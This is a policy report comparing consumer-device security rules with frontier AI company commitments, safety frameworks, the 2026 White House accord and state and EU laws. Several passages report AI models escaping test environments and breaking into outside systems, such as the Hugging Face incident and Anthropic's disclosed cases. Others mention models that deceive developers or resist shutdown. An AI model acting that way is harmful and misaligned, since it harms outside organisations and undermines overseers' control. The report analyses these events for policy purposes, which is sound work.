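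An advantage of the British list is that anyone can check whether a camera has a universal password, whereas "protection against unauthorized access" means little until someone specifies how much protection is enough. In Europe, standards bodies have to specify this, and their early work has worried security researchers. Panesar and colleagues examined the draft standard on handling vulnerabilities and thought that no one who reports flaws professionally had helped to write it. The draft would let a company receive reports through its ordinary customer service address, which has worked very badly in the past. It would also require a coordinator for reports only "where appropriate", so a company could decide that it didn't need one. If the final version keeps these provisions and the Commission cites it without restrictions, companies will be able to comply with a strong law while handling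 reports through a weak procedure.

Manufacturers that sell throughout Europe will probably design their products for the stricter EU rules. British buyers would then get better products without any change in British law, except from companies that sell only in Britain or make a cheaper version for it. The UK government must publish a review of its regulations by April 2029, and it began an interim review in 2026. According to the IoT Security Foundation's *PSTI Roundtable*, officials asked companies in August how the UK should respond to the Cyber Resilience Act. It is too early to call the British minimum locked in, because it has been in force for less than three years. Unlike OSHA, ministers could also raise it without proving a significant risk for each change.

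### Security labels in Singapore and the United States

A label lets buyers compare products instead of relying on a legal minimum. Singapore introduced a four-level label in 2020. Level 1 covers basics from EN 303 645, such as a ban on universal default passwords. Level 2 adds evidence that the company designed the product securely. For Level 3, a laboratory examines the software for known weaknesses, and for Level 4 its staff also try to break into the product. The scheme is voluntary for most products, but in 2021 Singapore made Level 1 compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers.

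The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer products, has only one level. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created it in March 2024, using criteria from the federal standards agency. Progress has been poor. UL Solutions, the testing company the FCC chose to run the program, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating its ties to China. In March 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks* noted that the US had no definite deadlines for putting its rules into effect.

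Government purchasing might lead some companies to get the mark. An executive order of June 2025 told agencies to amend their buying rules within a year, so that companies selling connected consumer products to the federal government would need the mark from January 4, 2027. Mondaq's *Understanding compliance FCC's final rule on IoT cybersecurity labeling* calls this a mandatory regime, but a company that sells only to households could still do so without the mark.

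Britain considered labels too and decided against them. Some respondents to the 2019 consultation objected that a printed label can't change when someone discovers a new flaw, and that labels leave buyers responsible for their own security. DCMS also cited a survey of 6,482 consumers. Among those who didn't rank security as one of their four main concerns when buying a device, 72% said they had assumed it was already built in. People who assume every product is secure won't pay extra for a higher level of security.

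Business customers seem to be more demanding than consumers. Copper Horse also tracks 48 companies that sell connected products to businesses, and 44 of them have a disclosure policy, more than twice the rate among consumer brands. The business suppliers had no equivalent British law to obey, but many of their customers employ people who ask about security. This fits Cheit's finding that private standards were stronger where large buyers insisted on them. A graded label could have the same effect if retailers refused to stock the lower levels.

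Governments still have to choose a legal minimum when a standard has grades, and they tend to choose the lowest. Singapore did so when it first regulated routers. The UK's regulations accept a Singapore label at "any level" as proof of compliance, so a product that a laboratory has tried and failed to break into has the same legal status as one with a Level 1 label. But with grades, a stricter requirement already exists, along with laboratories that can test for it and products that have passed. Singapore could therefore raise its minimum for routers by naming a higher level, whereas British ministers would have to decide which of the ten remaining guidelines to adopt, write them as legal duties and consult on the wording.

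## Frontier AI commitments: what companies promised and what they did

Since 2023, AI companies have made joint promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These promises mostly leave each company to decide how safe its own models must be. Britain's code for connected products, by contrast, set out what a device had to do, so a law could copy parts of it.

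### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack new models before release to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming
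- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to show users which sounds and images are AI-generated
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

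Leading companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI had paid outside experts to attack GPT-4, and published a report on the model's risks four months before the White House event. The promises about testing and reporting applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. They also didn't specify what test result should stop a release, so a company could find a serious flaw, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test.

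The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, made more specific promises at a summit in South Korea. Four more signed later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate.

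The main addition was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and one that set them high enough might never have to hold back a model.

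By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework, according to a count by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when the Seoul summit began. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the weeks around the deadline, much as the slower carmakers fitted automatic brakes just before their own deadline. A deadline and a result that outsiders could count seem to have had some effect even without a penalty, although eight companies did not publish in time.

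### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon.

The company then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. It can't test this by letting someone build a weapon, so it uses indirect measures: questions about laboratory methods, attempts by experts to extract dangerous instructions, and trials comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. A model can gain abilities between tests, so companies may test at set intervals or treat a result somewhat below the threshold as a warning.

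A model that reaches the threshold must have safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limit what users can do. Others protect the model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters.

If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to delay the release. If merely possessing the model is too dangerous, because someone could steal it or it might act against its developer, the company has to stop training.

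How much a framework constrains the company that wrote it depends on the wording. Suppose that 10% of novices produce a workable plan using the internet, and 25% do so with the model's help. The model has multiplied their success rate by 2.5, so if the company set its threshold at a doubling, the model has crossed it. If the threshold is just "significant help", managers must decide whether 2.5 times is significant after they have already spent heavily on the model. A numerical threshold therefore works like a performance standard, while vague wording leaves the framework closer to a management-system standard.

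Voluntary safety frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters and security than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it couldn't rule this out. Its policy required precautions in that case, although no American law did.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

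A company can change its framework whenever it likes. The table gives some of the main changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three | Looser | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Looser | Product rules can deal with it |
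| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser | The competitor's release would already have changed the risk |
| August 2025 | xAI | Replaces a draft about future models with a framework containing numerical limits | Tighter | Follows up on its promise to revise the draft |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation, and safety reviews before some large-scale internal uses | Tighter | New research, and risks from internal use |
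| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | Looser | Stopping alone would not make the world safer |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | Makes its reasoning easier to check |

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its promise to pause, which had been the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the policy, the first such framework, in September 2023 and said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts much of the stricter material in the industry part. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its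 chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors pressed ahead.

This argument is serious, but it supports a law that binds every company more than it supports trusting each company to bind itself. If one careful company stops, the others may reach the same capabilities a few months later with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic already faced that competition when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause has little value if it lapses when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

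OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about competitors. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the behavior of the least careful frontier company.

Meta's February 2025 framework used a related idea. Meta said it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" could exempt a dangerous model if a competitor's model already offers the same help. Under both frameworks, one company's careless release can make it easier for another company to justify its own.

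xAI's framework shows that a number doesn't guarantee a strict requirement. One of its limits used a test of whether a model lies when it is under pressure to do so. xAI would accept a dishonesty rate of less than one in two, so a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and pass. This resembles the carmakers' braking test, which a car could pass even if it hit the vehicle in front.

Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework. The first version, from May 2024, covered risks such as help with biological attacks and hacking. Later versions recommended security levels for model weights and dealt with models that might deceive their developers or resist shutdown. But Google argued that the value of its precautions depended on the rest of the field adopting similar ones.

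Companies have been more willing to expand the list of dangers and publish more reports than to keep promises that could halt their work. Their frameworks are therefore too easy to change, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with OSHA's chemical limits. DJI's geofence is a closer comparison because the company set itself a demanding rule and later withdrew it without breaking any law.

### Scores for keeping promises and for the promises themselves

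Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided each of the eight commitments into narrower criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The seven original signers averaged higher than those that joined later.

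Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves, so the low scores don't prove that their security was bad. But the public couldn't tell whether most of these companies had kept one of their most important promises. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

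*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, said which capabilities would make it pause development, or searched systematically for dangers it hadn't thought of.

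These scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with older industries, which have had decades to collect accident data. Frontier AI companies can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe the way an airline estimates engine failures. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already present in the 12 frameworks, so the industry was already able to close much of the gap.

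OpenAI's 83% and the best framework's 35% are compatible. The first figure measures companies against fairly vague promises, and the second measures their policies against what good risk management would require. A company can score well on the first by promising little and documenting it properly.

Vague wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published a report on its safety only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version experimental. The commitments set no deadline for such a report and named nobody to settle the dispute.

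Outside evaluators can check only so much from public documents. To check more, they need access to a company's models and unpublished test results, and under a voluntary promise the company decides how much access to give. They also can't order the company to change anything. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The nuclear industry's safety institute had more leverage because it could show its findings to a regulator with the power to shut a plant.

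### The warnings at OpenAI

Companies also test models internally, and in 2026 this testing caused harm when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. Emails seen by the newspaper indicated that executives had pushed for faster testing and that the company then tested without adequate security checks.

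This account comes from a newspaper's reading of internal emails, which may omit what managers decided in meetings. If it is accurate, staff had identified the danger, so the failure was not due to ignorance. OpenAI had signed both the 2023 and the 2024 commitments and had the highest score of any company for keeping the 2023 ones. Wang and colleagues could count its published reports, but they could not have found an ignored warning in an executive's email by surveying public documents.

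The incident also exposed a gap in the 2023 commitments, which concentrated on testing models before release. A model that can reach the internet during a test can harm outsiders before it is released. The Seoul text came closer to covering this because it extended risk assessment across a model's whole life.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed testing incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies made these disclosures themselves, which counts in favor of voluntary reporting, but disclosure after the fact did not protect the organizations whose systems the models had entered.

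OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud statute and argue that it is liable even though its models acted autonomously. If they win, companies will have a financial reason to take such warnings seriously, whatever they have promised.

### The White House accord of September 2026

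On September 29, 2026, the same day the Times published its report, President Trump signed a new set of promises at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Duball calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

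The text is about a page long and has four points:

1. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
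3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that problems are fixed.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

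| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models and report on them | Publish risk thresholds and stay below them | Set up controls and have others check them |
| Who sets the level of safety | Nobody | Each company | Each company |
| Outside checks | Red-teaming by outsiders | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" | An independent auditor |
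| Condition for stopping | None | Risks above the company's thresholds | None among the four points |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The accord improves on the earlier texts by calling for an auditor and making directors responsible for following up. OpenAI's executives might have found it harder to set aside security warnings if an independent committee had to receive them. But the accord drops the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. It also has fewer signers. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 promises, did not sign, and neither did any company outside the United States.

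### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
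| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, but they are less useful for judging safety. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee could meet on the day those standards are due. The first review can therefore hardly show whether the controls work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five milestones requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

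The wording about the board is also weaker than the rest. Companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that tried and failed to arrange one would still have kept its commitment.

Auditors for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program could certify procedures but had no emissions limit to check. Audits of the AI companies could have the same problem, because the companies will be writing their own minimum standards. If a standard requires that a model under test have no route to the internet, an auditor can try to find one. If it only requires the company to "manage access appropriately", the auditor can confirm little more than that a policy exists.

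Publishing the results by company name would also help, as it seems to have done with the carmakers' braking pledge. The task force could do this with the dates it has already set.

December 2026 also brought the Dumfries House Principles, a further statement on AI that takes its name from a country house in Scotland.

### A start or a substitute

Several signers presented the accord as unfinished. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the same phrase. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions open.

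The record since 2023 gives this view some support. One company had a safety framework in autumn 2023, and 12 had one by March 2025. Frameworks also gave legislators a model, since later laws require some developers to publish them. If the accord follows the same course, the audits that six companies are now arranging could become the basis of a compulsory system with experienced auditors.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled. He said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu writes that the accord makes self-regulation the government's formal response to a run of alarming safety failures. Critics think that response is inadequate. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation"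 and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

The critics' concern fits experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, which found that a promise to do little can weaken support for regulation almost as much as a promise to do a lot, provided the whole industry joins. Most voters may see six famous companies at the White House as the whole industry, even with Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers absent.

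It is harder to show that the accord has prevented a law. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the impasse on a lack of consensus and on the speed of the technology, which had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. On this evidence, the accord looks more like a result of the missing law than its cause. The evidence would be stronger if an official rejected a particular bill because the accord made it unnecessary, much as NHTSA cited the braking pledge when it refused to write a rule.

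The accord may still make the next bill harder to pass. Opponents can now point to auditors and board committees, and most legislators won't be able to tell how much those auditors examined. In the forestalling model, citizens lose most when they overestimate what a voluntary measure is worth, so keeping the audit results private would harm them. The companies' expectations about legislation have also shifted. In 2023 the signers intended their promises to last until regulation replaced them, but the 2026 text treats regulation as something that might make sense one day.

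## Laws built on AI companies' own promises

The White House accord of September 2026 defers legislation, but several governments had already turned companies' earlier promises into law. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. All four laws rely heavily on the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit.

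### Promises and laws compared

| Duty | Companies' promises, 2023–24 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, with thresholds the company chooses | Give it to the regulator, and publish a summary where that helps to assess or reduce risk | Publish it and follow it | As California | As California |
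| Assess dangerous capabilities | Yes, by any method | Yes, with detailed rules on testing | Explain the method and summarize the results | As California | As California |
| Report incidents | Share information about risks, with no deadline | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Yes |
| Admit outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Yes, with two exceptions | Disclose any use of them | As California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |

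The state laws add least to companies' earlier promises in two areas, frameworks and testing. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows that both laws list the same ten subjects for a framework, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Neither law prescribes a test. A company must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it still sets the threshold itself, as it did under the Seoul commitments. The Illinois law closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

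Incident reporting changed more. In 2023 companies promised to share information about risks with governments, but it would have been hard to argue that a company broke that promise by waiting six months. Companies now have deadlines for reporting incidents, and California can fine them for missing one.

California and New York require no more outside evaluation than the companies had promised. A company must explain how it uses third parties, but it can lawfully use none. Illinois requires an audit, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the audit covers compliance with the Act and the company's internal controls, which an auditor could check without testing a model.

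The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth as many operations.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act contains little detail on how to make a powerful model safe. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models provides the missing detail. The Commission's AI Office picked independent experts to write it, and about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts. The final version came out in July 2025.

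The drafters narrowed the code as they went. Early drafts required every developer of the most powerful models to examine the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft made this optional. The final version requires them to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

The duty to use outside evaluators also shrank. A company may skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies argued that even this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.

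Even after these cuts, the code requires much more than the Seoul commitments did. A company must decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The code is also stricter than the Act on misuse. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act pays relatively little attention to people misusing AI agents, while the code requires extensive safeguards. They also warn that leaving so much to companies' discretion could weaken the constraints.

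By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act.

Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office checks them mainly against the code and can count their adherence in their favor when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonized standard can give. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Meta therefore avoided the code's detailed measures but must still comply with the Act, whereas an AI company that declined to sign the White House accord has no duty under it.

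Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it's too early to tell how strictly the office will interpret the code.

### Holding a company to its own framework

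California's SB 53 lets companies decide how safe a model must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. A large developer must follow the framework it wrote, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is complying. The Seoul commitments included neither legal penalties nor a ban on such statements.

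The case for this design is that companies have much of the expertise and the technology changes quickly. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a government may entrench an ineffective policy by acting too early or may leave people exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose their practices and letting officials check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

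But a company can also weaken its framework. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards for any model that more than doubles novices' success at planning a biological attack. If the company's new model multiplies their success by 2.5, releasing it without those safeguards would break SB 53. But if the company first raises the threshold from double to triple, it can legally release the same model without them.

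A company that changed its framework would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the state couldn't reject the justification. The wording seems to let a company change its limit, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Each release would have to come with a report summarizing the risk assessment, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

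California's SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The law required Anthropic to publish and explain the change, but gave California no power to refuse it.

Companies also have a perverse incentive to set vague limits, because the attorney general can easily check whether a company kept to a numerical limit, while a vague one leaves room for argument. The penalty is small, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue per violation for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the vaguer promise.

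Alternatively, the law can set the safety requirements itself. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The attorney general could have argued that multiplying novices' success by 2.5 was an unreasonable risk, even if the company's framework allowed it. If the law had fixed the limit at a doubling, a company could not have avoided it by rewriting its framework.

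The EU's approach lies between these two. A signatory of the code sets its own risk limits but must explain changes to the AI Office. The office can then decide that the company no longer meets the Act's separate duty to reduce serious risks. To make that decision, it needs staff who understand the tests well enough to challenge the company's engineers.

Setting the content also has drawbacks. Nobody knows whether a doubling is the right limit, and a test that works this year may be useless for next year's models. OSHA's chemical limits show the risk of writing numbers into a law that is hard to change. A general ban on unreasonable risk would stay useful longer, but companies might not know what it allowed until a court ruled. Of these options, California's is the easiest to write and the least likely to require something foolish, but it gives the public the least protection from a company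 that changes its mind.

### What legislators took out

California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Many AI companies and investors lobbied against it.

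Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which emphasized transparency and became the basis for SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the new focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

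SB 53 and RAISE both lost some provisions before passage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| SB 53: maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| SB 53: revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
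| SB 53: some kinds of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |
| RAISE: models that pose an unreasonable risk | Deployment banned | No ban |
| RAISE: report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| RAISE: deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 | 50 |

New York's amendments weakened the Act in some ways but strengthened it in others, since copying California also added model reports and lowered the casualty threshold. New York's regulators can also write detailed rules under the Act, while California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, so New York may find its law easier to tighten.

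The committee's staff listed the cuts to SB 53 as changes made "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

One of these cuts, to incident reporting, soon looked like a mistake. SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A company would probably not have to report a model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's apparently did at Hugging Face in 2026, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to such incidents, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

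Ten months after California dropped audits, Illinois became the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A summary of the findings and a redacted report must be public. In September 2026, California created a system for certifying organizations that review AI models for safety risks, which the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country. A companion law regulates AI auditors. Neither creates a general duty to hire an auditor. Lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

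### Proposals from late 2026

Under the White House accord, companies are to hire auditors and write their own minimum standards. A proposal goes further than this only if it lets someone other than the companies set the standards, makes the audit results public, or gives a government the power to act on them.

California's proposal goes furthest. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations that state officials published on November 18 after consulting four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The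 state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

No company has promised to accept a shutdown order or a cap from a government. The shutdown power also reverses the position Newsom took in 2024, when he vetoed a related requirement. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, CSIS found that such provisions had lost support, and none of the newer state bills it studied in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had one. Newsom's agencies revived the idea within five months, after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. The agencies' proposals are only recommendations so far, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to work on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

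In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks compulsory, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin announced the bill in July 2026, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would go further than the companies' promises because it would be legally binding, and it would create a new federal duty to report incidents, but its main elements resemble what Illinois already requires.

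The Act's effect on state laws is harder to determine. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft, also by Obernolte and Trahan, that would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan released a revised version in November with a federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

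A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. If Congress required yearly audits and California gave itself a shutdown power, the state could keep that power under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress may not pass either soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

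Congress could also settle for a narrower power than California's, such as a law that lets the government block a model only by showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Even this would go beyond companies' current promises, but the government would have to prove its case against a company that holds most of the evidence.

A preemption clause in such a law could matter more than the rest of it. If the clause overrode a California law that includes a shutdown power, Californians could have less protection than if Congress had done nothing.

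Australia announced six planned duties on November 10. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them:

1. Have security controls during development and deployment.
2. Manage serious risks from models.
3. Permit independent evaluations.
4. Report incidents quickly.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

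Most of these duties resemble existing promises, but a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The sixth duty goes furthest beyond the promises, because a company couldn't meet it just by following a framework it wrote years earlier. It might also avoid tying the law to one dated edition of a standard. How strict it would be depends on who writes the standards. The government has given no date for a bill.

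### Whether the promises helped or narrowed the laws

The companies' safety frameworks gave legislators existing practices to draw on. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, so opponents could hardly argue that SB 53's requirements were impossible to meet. In July 2025, when SB 53 was still before California's legislature and RAISE was awaiting the governor's decision in New York, Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules as a model for legislators. CSIS compared nine texts: that proposal, the Seoul commitments, the EU code and six state bills. All nine require a framework, some disclosure of it, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

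Making a promise compulsory helps even when the law copies it closely. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer without a framework risks a penalty. The law also requires large developers to protect employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

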